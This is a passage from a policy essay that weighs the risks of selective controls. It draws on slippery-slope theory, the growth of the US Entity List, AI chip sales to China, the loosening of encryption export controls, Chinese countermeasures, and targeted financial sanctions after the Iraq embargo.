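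Officials often refuse a user because of what that user might do, and this prediction remains hard to check. A reviewer can confirm every fact in the file without learning whether the prediction is right. Mistaken approvals become known when a buyer builds a weapon, but refusing a buyer who would have built nothing looks like a success because no harm occurs. Even officials with no political motive will tend to refuse more over time if they learn only from their mistaken approvals.

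### Small steps

The prediction that one control will lead to a worse one is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments have a poor reputation. In a 1985 article, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguished the "instant case", which is the decision at hand and may be quite reasonable, from the "danger case" that people fear will follow. The law professor Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines the slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision that someone finds appealing materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision that he or she opposes.

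A common objection is that if a sensible line separates the two decisions, society can accept one and stop before the other. In the philosopher Wilbren van der Burg's version, people who trust their democracy's checks and balances can expect to stop later if they can stop now. Volokh replies that the "we" who would have to stop later may be different people, which is why the definition refers to others. Even if the line is clear, most voters may prefer to draw it somewhere else.

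He gives an example of how this could happen without anyone changing their views. A town considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters oppose any cameras. Another 20 per cent want cameras only if the police soon reuse the tapes and do not use face recognition. The remaining 60 per cent would like permanent archives and face recognition as well. But 30 per cent of those in the last two groups would vote against any scheme because of the expense.

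| Proposal | Support before the town buys cameras | Support once the cameras are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras with limits | 56% (14% + 42%) | Already adopted |
| Cameras with archives and face recognition | 42% | 60% |

In Volokh's example, only the limited scheme has enough votes to pass at first. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the full scheme costs nothing extra, so those who objected only to the expense now support it. By voting for the limited scheme, those who wanted cameras with limits have helped bring about the full scheme they opposed.

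A licensing system has similar costs. To restrict one product to certain users, an authority has to build a register, train inspectors and find a way to check identities, but adding a second product is then much cheaper. Volokh cites the privacy scholar Peter Swire, who observed that the US government introduced Social Security numbers with an assurance that they would not serve as national identity numbers. Once the system existed, it was tempting to use the numbers for many other purposes.

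Existing rules can also change people's opinions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people may assume the reasons behind an existing law are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Controls based on national security seem especially likely to have this effect, because national security can be a reason for many other controls.

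The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that governments seldom reverse such steps. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US government takes on new powers in wars and depressions and afterwards gives up only some of them, an effect he compared to a ratchet. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict dealings with wartime enemies, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks. But Higgs was writing about the government's overall scope, and individual controls do end. The United States abandoned most wartime price controls and rationing soon after the Second World War.

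The sceptics have good arguments. Schauer thought that people widely exaggerate slippery-slope claims and that listeners should be suspicious of them. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, expands on his point that a danger should not count if it is only logically possible. A government that can tax income could in theory tax it at 100 per cent, but it has no incentive to wreck its own economy. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people find these arguments suggestive even when the details are vague or missing.

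Volokh concedes that he could not offer case histories as proof, because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. England, New York City and Australia all registered guns and later confiscated some, but he does not claim to know that registration was responsible. He considers six ways registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: the police would know where to look, and the register may give them legal grounds for a search. He also notes that registration might energise gun owners and make confiscation less likely.

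Drift can even lead to less control. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the rule that lets governments ban obscene material, partly because the legal test for obscenity was so hard to apply. An office that must judge each application on detailed facts faces the same difficulty, and might respond by approving nearly everyone.

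The premise is therefore weaker than the others if it has to stand alone. Small steps explain why gradual change meets so little resistance, but not what drives it. Lobbying and the ease of singling people out could drive it. LaFollette writes that even when a slippery-slope argument is cogent, some other argument can usually capture its insight with less baggage. "This register will make it easy to refuse journalists" is such an argument, and one can test it by looking at how easy refusing them would be and who would want to. A further limit is that Volokh wrote mainly about legislators, voters and judges. He thought much of his analysis might apply to administrative decisions, through which most selective controls change, but he did not examine them closely.

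### Firms that refuse too many

A bank, exporter or internet provider that carries out a control has to decide which customers are worth the risk. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from a customer and would be fined $100,000 if the customer were under sanctions. It should close the account if it puts the chance of that above 1 in 1,000. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the cut-off falls to 1 in 10,000. The bank will then drop customers it considers 99.95 per cent certain to be innocent, even though the government has added no names to its sanctions list.

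AI companies may behave similarly. *d/acc* mentions identity checks, surveillance and "locking out large regions of the world" among the possible side effects of making these companies liable for what their users do.

Firms' excess refusals may not belong in an argument about selective controls, because firms are cautious under neutral rules too. A company limited to ten units of compute may stop at eight to be safe. The refusals also fall on customers who look risky, who are not necessarily anyone's political enemies. A competitor might serve those customers, and the government could issue guidance that tells firms what they can safely do.

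A company that stops at eight units gives up its own output, but a bank that closes an account passes most of the loss to the customer, so it has less reason to be accurate. Competing banks face the same fine and will probably make the same decision. Officials can also exploit the bank's caution, since a remark to its compliance department may be enough to get an opponent's account closed without an order that the opponent could challenge. Guidance can reduce the problem, but it takes effort from officials who get no credit for the customers banks keep.

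### Why choose among users at all

Defenders of selective controls point out that a hospital and a hostile army may order the same chip. For a government facing an adversary, the purpose of the control is to tell them apart. Pinchis-Paulsen quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, who called such trade controls a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Cutting off everyone equally would give up that advantage and hurt allies.

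Sparing bystanders is also a moral aim. The United Nations embargo on Iraq in the 1990s is the usual example of the harm a control on a whole population can do. If officials know which few people create a danger, it seems wrong to make everyone else suffer for the sake of equal treatment.

How far this argument holds depends on the size of the danger and how well officials can recognise it. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten of 1,000 users are dangerous and each will do a certain amount of harm unless stopped. Stopping any user loses society 1 unit of benefit. A neutral control stops everyone, so it prevents all the harm but loses 1,000 units. A licensing office that correctly refuses eight of the ten dangerous users and wrongly refuses 20 of the others loses 28.

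If each dangerous user would do harm worth 50, the neutral control prevents 500 of harm at a cost of 1,000, while the office prevents 400 at a cost of 28. If each would do harm worth 10,000, the neutral control is better, because the two users the office misses would do 20,000 of damage. The two approaches are equally good when the harm per dangerous user is 486, or about 122 if the office recognises only two of the ten. Licensing thus suits moderate dangers that come from recognisable people. A neutral control makes more sense when one mistake could be catastrophic, or when nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous, which is roughly how Buterin sees superintelligent AI.

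Defenders also point out that an authority can use a cheap control sooner. If a suspected danger would lead the ten users to do harm worth 10,000 in total, stopping everyone is worthwhile only when officials put the chance that the danger is real above 10 per cent. Using the licensing office is worthwhile above about 0.35 per cent. An authority with the cheaper control can therefore act on a faint warning, see what happens and correct its mistakes. One that can only stop everybody has to wait, and may face such an outcry that it never acts. A control that officials have never used may also fail when they need it.

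Critics would say that this advantage is also what makes abuse possible, since a power that lets an honest official act on a faint warning also lets a dishonest one act on a pretext. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay about AI companies that race ahead to gain more time for safety, Buterin borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are in the right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. The essay does not apply this to licences and lists, but a power to refuse named users looks like a symmetric weapon, since it works just as well for whoever wins the next election. The defenders' and critics' examples rest on opposite assumptions about whether the licensing office tries to find the dangerous users.

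Some proposals try to spare bystanders without choosing among users. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that the companies then shift compute away from research on more capable systems. In their illustration, such research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The limit applies to an activity rather than to particular users, and customers would get more computing power. But someone must decide what counts as research on more capable systems, and an auditor could be stricter with one company than another, so the scheme would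 reduce selection without removing it.

Fear of drift can do harm. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases in which most people think a measure is good, but it fails because some of them fear what it will lead to. A licensing law that would save lives might fail for this reason. He suggests blocking the feared step in advance. If the courts reliably protected a limited right to own guns, he argues, some gun owners could support registration without worrying about confiscation. On this reasoning, people who favour selective controls have reason to want firm limits on them, because the limits make the controls easier to pass.

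### What each side expects the record to show

Both sides can accept that some officials abuse some controls, so they have to look for patterns that would differ depending on who is right.

If the critics are right, the share of decisions outside a control's original purpose should rise over the years without a new public decision. The additional targets should often be opponents of the government or rivals of well-connected firms, and exemptions should go to users who can organise. If the defenders are right, that share should stay small and roughly steady, and the targets should change when the danger does. Firms' refusals are a separate test, because the critics expect them to increase whenever penalties rise, even if the list stays the same.

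Both accounts can explain why few people are removed from a list if those on it are still doing what put them there. The accounts differ about people who have stopped. Defenders should expect officials to remove them fairly soon, partly because a list gives people no reason to reform if reforming doesn't get them off it. Critics would expect most of them to stay on the list, and would expect those who get off to have good lawyers or a government willing to bargain for them.

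The two sides also disagree about the effect of outside review, in which a court or another independent body can see the evidence and overturn a decision. If officials single people out because the officials are unlikely to be caught, controls with effective review should drift much less than controls without it. If officials mostly act in good faith, review should make little difference. Comparing the same control before and after it gained independent review, to see whether its targets changed, is more useful than counting known abuses. A count could mislead because courts bring abuses to light, so a country with strong courts might have 50 documented cases while one whose officials never have to explain themselves has none.

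## Export controls

The United States has controlled exports in peacetime since the 1940s, under both parties and against changing adversaries, so there is a long record for checking these predictions. Some controls restrict products based on what they can do, and others restrict buyers by name. Officials have often loosened the limits on products, but the lists of named buyers have mostly grown.

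### How a US control works

An exporter first checks the product against the Commerce Control List, published by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The list gives each sensitive item a number and usually describes it by measurable properties, such as a chip's processing speed. The exporter then uses the number to check whether the item needs a licence for its destination. Most ordinary goods need no licence for most countries.

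The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List. Since August 2020 the list's licence requirement for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei has extended to many products made abroad with American technology. As a result, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), the items officials have approved for Huawei include exercise equipment and office furniture.

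The Commerce Department reviews applications together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. For most parties on the list, officials start from a presumption of denial. They set more flexible terms for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2019 and 2020. Lobbying by American suppliers could explain the difference, since they had far more to lose over Huawei than over a small trading firm. The difference could also reflect the wide range of harmless goods that a company of Huawei's size buys.

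From 2018 to 2023, officials decided 3,934 applications involving Chinese parties on the list. They approved 2,641, or 67 per cent, worth about $335 billion. The applications they refused, revoked or returned without a decision were worth $545 billion, so by value they approved only 38 per cent. Neither figure measures actual trade, because exporters often leave part of a licence unused. Exporters also tend to apply when they expect to succeed, which raises the approval rate.

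A release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, which BIS identifies by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Two engineers in the same office may therefore have different rights to read the same design.

BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for a product or customer when the published rules do not. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. In August 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told investors that it had received one about its A100 and H100 chips. Six weeks later, BIS published a rule for the whole industry. Nvidia disclosed the letter because it is a listed company, but a privately owned firm might not have done so. Like these letters, the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models applied to one company.

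### Changing purposes

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It worked by informal agreement, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Its treatment of China changed with diplomatic relations. In the 1950s members applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the stricter limits in 1957. By the mid-1980s, when Western governments saw China as a counterweight to Moscow, CoCom was letting it buy technology that the Soviet Union could not. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

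BIS first published the Entity List three years later to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In August 2008 a new rule widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to BIS, the rule also set out how a listed party can ask to be removed.

"Foreign policy" covers very different targets. BIS added Russian companies after Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine. In May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 destinations, according to the Belfer Center's *United States Entity List*, a study of the list's growth. A week later President Trump said a trade deal with China might include Huawei. In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang, including companies that make surveillance cameras and face recognition software.

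Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List*, used a language model to extract the official reason for each listing since 1997. Weapons of mass destruction account for 13 per cent of the reasons, conventional weapons for 33 per cent, advanced computing for 8 per cent, and human rights and surveillance for 4 per cent. The largest category, at 35 per cent, is helping others to evade controls. Some of those cases must concern nuclear or missile programmes, but even if all of them did, more than half of the listings would still fall outside the list's original purpose of controlling weapons of mass destruction.

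In October 2022 BIS turned to countrywide limits, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the limits a year later. BIS called such technological limits a "more durable and effective approach" than focusing on particular companies and case-by-case reviews. Companies can design products to stay within published limits, as Nvidia did by making weaker chips for Chinese customers.

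The "affiliates rule" of September 2025 extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. This closed a gap that let listed firms buy through subsidiaries. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), an annual count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could have raised the number of restricted Chinese firms from about 1,300 to more than 20,000.

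China responded with broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025, both governments suspended their measures, and BIS suspended its rule for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the bureau's legal powers at length but gives no security reason for the delay.

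### Why names stay on the list

The Belfer Center counted nearly 1,200 names on the Entity List by early 2021, about nine times as many as a decade earlier. Subtracting removals from additions in Lei and colleagues' data gives roughly 3,500 by March 2025, although the two studies count affiliates differently. BIS counted 218 Chinese entries in 2018 and 787 at the end of 2023. The figures for yearly additions come from CNAS, including its 2024 report, and from Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

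| Period | Names added to the Entity List |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 110 a year on average |
| 2022 | about 530 |
| 2023 | 467 |
| 2024 | 523 |
| 2025 | 183 |
| January to 26 June 2026 | none |

The 2022 figure follows from CNAS's average of 507 a year for 2022 to 2024. Much of that surge was a response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Lei and colleagues counted 3,547 additions and 69 removals between 1997 and March 2025, a removal rate of less than 2 per cent. Their count of removals is too low, since four rules alone, in 2000, 2011, 2016 and 2017, removed 76 names. But even if the true number were three times their count, officials would have removed under 6 per cent of the names in 28 years.

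The procedure makes it hard to remove a name from the list. An interagency committee with members from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. If each of the four departments independently agreed to a deserved removal 80 per cent of the time, all four would agree only 41 per cent of the time. BIS estimates that a removal request takes the listed party about 15 hours to prepare. It treats the committee's decision as final, with no appeal under its ordinary appeals procedure. The committee is also supposed to review the list regularly to check whether each name still belongs there.

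Some of the growth reflects changes among the targets. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for seeking American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company later changed its name twice, and Koren and Spicher describe how BIS amended the entry each time. Lei and colleagues counted 1,192 similar revisions. They also found that bursts of listings against Russia, Iran and China tended to build over a presidential term and peak near its end. They attribute this to the time a new administration needs to settle its priorities, in which case the pattern would reflect staffing and politics as well as danger.

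The pause in adding names to the list after October 2025 is harder to explain by danger. It followed the truce with China, when the Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting that country, and by late June 2026 it was the longest gap since 2008. Koren and Spicher warn that a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant firms, because smuggling networks keep finding new intermediaries. The pause is what we would expect if diplomacy decides when officials add names, but not if officials simply keep adding them.

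### Chips as bargaining goods

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let close allies buy advanced chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and barred sales to countries under arms embargoes, including China. It also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

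BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. In the intervening 18 months, it was unclear which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials who leave a rule in place without enforcing it have a good deal of discretion, since they could later decide to enforce it against a particular company.

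The chip sales to China went further, because the government took a share of the proceeds. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier limits. It relented that summer, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. Later that year Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump had asked him for 50 per cent, he had offered 15, and Trump had decided on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

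A rule of January 2026 set the remaining terms:

- Officials review each application individually.
- Sales to China may not exceed half the volume that Nvidia sells in the United States, as the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* explains, and the chips may not go to military uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).
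- The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

Collecting the money as a tariff may matter legally, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application.

These terms were still in force in early December 2026, but the trade had stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

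There is a security case for selling some chips. Since 1969, Congress has required officials to consider whether a foreign buyer could get a comparable product elsewhere, because refusing the sale would then hurt American industry and protect little. An official might reasonably conclude that China should keep depending on older Nvidia chips. But the military value of a chip does not fall when the US Treasury takes a larger share, so that argument does not explain why 25 per cent is acceptable and 15 per cent is too little. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the H200 decision and gave it until 15 January 2026. BIS issued its rule the week of that deadline.

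*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records objections from both parties at a hearing on 3 December. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him do so.

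### Drift, or policy changed in the open?

A control drifts only if it changes without a new public decision. Most of the changes described here were open changes of policy. BIS published the wider grounds for the Entity List in 2008, and it also published the chip limits, the affiliates rule and its suspension, and the terms for the H200. The list's purpose has changed a great deal since 1997, but anyone could follow the changes in the Federal Register.

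The definition also includes whether opponents could contest the change, and the evidence that they could is weaker. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments before acting. The affiliates rule and its suspension both took effect immediately. The November 2026 rule that rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a large new control on the day it appeared, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Under this control, exporters need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s provide.

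The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but generally exempts data centres whose parent company is American. Two identical data centres in Johor can therefore face different requirements because of who owns them. The rule has distinguished among users from the start. The worry about smuggling partly justifies this, since an American parent is easier to investigate and punish, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

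BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. By law the Commerce Department administers these controls, so that power appears to have moved outside the department, at least for this rule. BIS did not explain the arrangement.

Individual licences come closest to drift, because the law keeps them confidential. The public learned how officials were applying the H200 terms only when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 act to publish the data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and officials approved more than 879,000. The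 approvals cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon has designated both companies as Chinese military companies.

That looks hard to reconcile with a ban on military use, but the designation does not itself forbid exports, and both companies run enormous civilian businesses. Deciding whether the approvals broke the published terms would require the case files. The relaxation clearly suited one well-organised seller, whose chief executive had lobbied for months and could negotiate with the president in person. That is closer to Olson's account of who lobbies than to Buterin's forecast, in which the exemptions go to a government's own military.

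The Entity List names foreign parties, so it offers little evidence about whether administrations target domestic opponents. An administration that wanted to punish an American critic would need another tool.

### Controls that shrank

In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but a 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley tried enough of them on a network of university computers to break a message in three and a half hours.

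Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that computer source code is speech, which the US constitution protects. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority objected to how much discretion officials had, with no firm deadline for a decision and no prompt review by a court. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

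The court never ruled, because the government changed the rules first. From January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length after one technical review, and anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Exports to embargoed countries and some foreign government customers remained more tightly restricted. The lawsuit contributed to the change, but American software companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The old rules had also become slightly absurd, since it was legal to export an encryption program printed in a book but not the same program on a disk.

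Controls on computers followed a similar path. Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second and required a licence to export those above a set speed. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, the limit was 7,000 in 1996. Successive presidents raised it five times, to 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have become 16 times faster over the same period, so most of the increase only kept pace with the technology. A limit left at 7,000 would soon have covered ordinary office machines. A 1999 Apple television advertisement joked about the problem by showing tanks surrounding the company's new desktop computer.

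Officials have also removed names in batches. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Commerce Department added many of their government bodies and companies to the Entity List. In March 2000 it removed 51 Indian names, saying it wanted to concentrate on those most directly involved in proliferation. This change, which Congress had encouraged, brought the list back toward its original purpose. A larger reversal began eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when President Bush needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and waived the sanctions on both countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001) removed more names that autumn. In 2011, after a joint statement by the U.S. and Indian governments, BIS's *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls* removed another nine Indian names, although India still had nuclear weapons.

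The encryption and computer limits had two advantages over the Entity List. First, they burdened Americans who could lobby, vote and sue, and Bernstein had a constitutional claim because the rule restricted his own speech. A foreign company on the list usually has none of these options, although courts have sometimes helped firms on other American blacklists. Second, it was easy to see when the limits were out of date. Anyone could compare the legal maximum with the computers in a shop, but few people can tell whether a trading firm in Dubai has stopped supplying Iran.

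Officials who loosen a limit on a product also don't have to vouch for any buyer. If an official removes a company's name from the list and the company later turns up in a missile programme, that official is clearly to blame. Raising a product's speed limit instead spreads the responsibility across thousands of buyers whom nobody examined. This probably explains as much as the voting rule does about why names stay on the list.

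Even so, names can come off a list. BIS removed nine in 2016 after they asked, and BIS's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* took off seven more the following year. These removals support the defenders, who expect officials to release people who no longer pose a risk, but they are few compared with the batches removed after diplomacy. Product limits can also tighten, as BIS's chip limits did in October 2023 after Nvidia designed two products to fit just beneath the old ones.

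### China's controls

China has built a similar system and has been more open about using it to retaliate. According to the Belfer Center, rules from September 2020 let China's commerce ministry put a foreign company on the Unreliable Entity List for endangering the country's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for discriminating against a Chinese firm. Officials who list an American company in response to an American measure are doing what the rules provide for, so it is hard to call this drift. Using the list to retaliate also makes it harder for companies to know how to stay off it, since they can be listed for what their government does.

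In April 2025, as China and the United States were raising tariffs on each other, China put 16 American entities on its export control list and banned selling them goods with both civilian and military uses. It has since suspended the ban, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a further two months from 10 November, during which exporters may apply for licences. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) describes the same extension for 11 entities on the Unreliable Entity List. The new period is nearly the same as the American one for the affiliates rule, which suggests that each side is keeping its control ready in case the other reinstates its own.

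Beijing also controls chip imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached Chinese companies in August 2026 under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. A company such as Tencent therefore needed approval for the same purchase from Washington, which was weighing the military risk, and from Beijing, which was weighing dependence on foreign suppliers.

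On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

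The exemption resembles the American treatment of open encryption code after 2000. It depends on whether a technology is public, which outsiders can check and which has nothing to do with who the user is. But it covers only what developers have already released, so a Chinese company that wants to publish the weights of a new model in a restricted category would apparently still need a licence. Officials could issue a simplified licence to one developer within days and leave another waiting for months.

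## Financial sanctions

A company on the Entity List has trouble buying American goods, but a person under American financial sanctions may be unable to keep a bank account or pay with a card. Governments used to aim most sanctions at whole countries. They turned to named individuals in the 1990s, largely because they believed an embargo on Iraq had harmed Iraqi children.

### The embargo on Iraq

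In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, apart from medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. After an American-led coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait the next year, the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after an invasion removed Saddam Hussein. The embargo made no distinction between the few Iraqis who had some say in these matters and the great majority who had none. Saddam's government ran the rationing system and much of the smuggling, so it could treat the two groups differently.

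From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, which brought case-by-case decisions into the embargo. Members of a Security Council committee could hold up contracts for goods they suspected had a military use. Iraq's government chose its own suppliers and took bribes from many of them.

Ordinary Iraqis suffered. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, malnutrition rose among young children, and an analysis by Iraq's health ministry found that health funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. But the same paper shows that the economy was collapsing well before the embargo, with output per person falling by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Researchers had to separate the effects of sanctions from those of two wars and bad management, while Iraq's government wanted the world to blame the sanctions.

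*Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* compares two widely differing estimates of child deaths in Iraq. Blacker and colleagues (2003) estimated that the 1991 war and the sanctions caused between 380,000 and 480,000 deaths among children under five from 1991 to 1998. Mason and colleagues estimated at most 68,000 excess deaths from 1991 to 1996. Per year, the first estimate is about 47,500 to 60,000 deaths and the second is at most about 11,000.

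The higher figures go back to a 1999 survey in which UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the Iraqi government asked mothers about their children's births and deaths. In the parts of the country Saddam controlled, the death rate among under-fives appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued, so its total also depended on an assumed trend.

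Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with several conducted after Saddam's fall. The later surveys covered the same years and showed no large and lasting rise in child deaths after 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 survey.

This undermines the most common argument against controls on whole populations, that the Iraq embargo killed half a million children. The embargo did help to impoverish millions of people who had not chosen to invade Kuwait, which is still an argument against such controls. But policymakers in the 1990s acted on the figures they had at the time. The Council imposed its last embargo on a country's entire trade, against Haiti, in 1994. After that it preferred to freeze the assets of named leaders, ban their travel and restrict particular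 goods, such as arms and diamonds.

In *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011), the political scientist Daniel Drezner found no systematic evidence that these "smart" sanctions are better than broad ones at changing a government's behaviour. He thought they did help the governments imposing them politically, by letting them show they were acting without starving civilians. If he is right, officials have a reason to keep adding names whether or not it changes the target's behaviour.

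### How a listing works

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. An executive order then describes who may be sanctioned, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes names on its Specially Designated Nationals list. OFAC doesn't warn people before listing them, because they could move their money first.

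The sanctions order covering the International Criminal Court, for example, freezes any property of a listed person that is in the United States or in an American's hands, according to *Prost v. Trump* (2026), a complaint by three of the court's judges. The order also forbids Americans to provide funds, goods or services to a listed person, and violators face up to 20 years in prison. Under OFAC's general practice, the freeze extends to any company in which listed people own at least half. The suspended "affiliates rule" for exports copies this ownership test.

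The dollar extends the list's reach far beyond the United States. When a trader in Dubai pays a supplier in Mumbai in dollars, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts at New York banks, which must freeze the money if either party is on the list. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars through New York on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

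A bank that avoids dollars still risks sanctions, because American officials can list foreigners who materially assist someone already on the sanctions list. A bank that lost its New York accounts would struggle to stay in business, so the threat works even where American courts have no jurisdiction.

### Why banks refuse more than they must

The bank in the earlier example closed the accounts of customers it thought were almost certainly innocent, because the fine for a mistake was so large. American civil penalties for breaking sanctions strengthen this incentive, because they can apply even if the bank did not know its customer was on the list.

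Screening customers against a sanctions list is expensive because it can produce many false matches. If a bank has a million customers, ten of them on the list, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others because their names look similar, staff have to check about 10,000 innocent people to find the ten. At half an hour each, those checks take about 5,000 hours, and the bank's cheapest response may be to stop accepting customers from the countries where the matching names are common.

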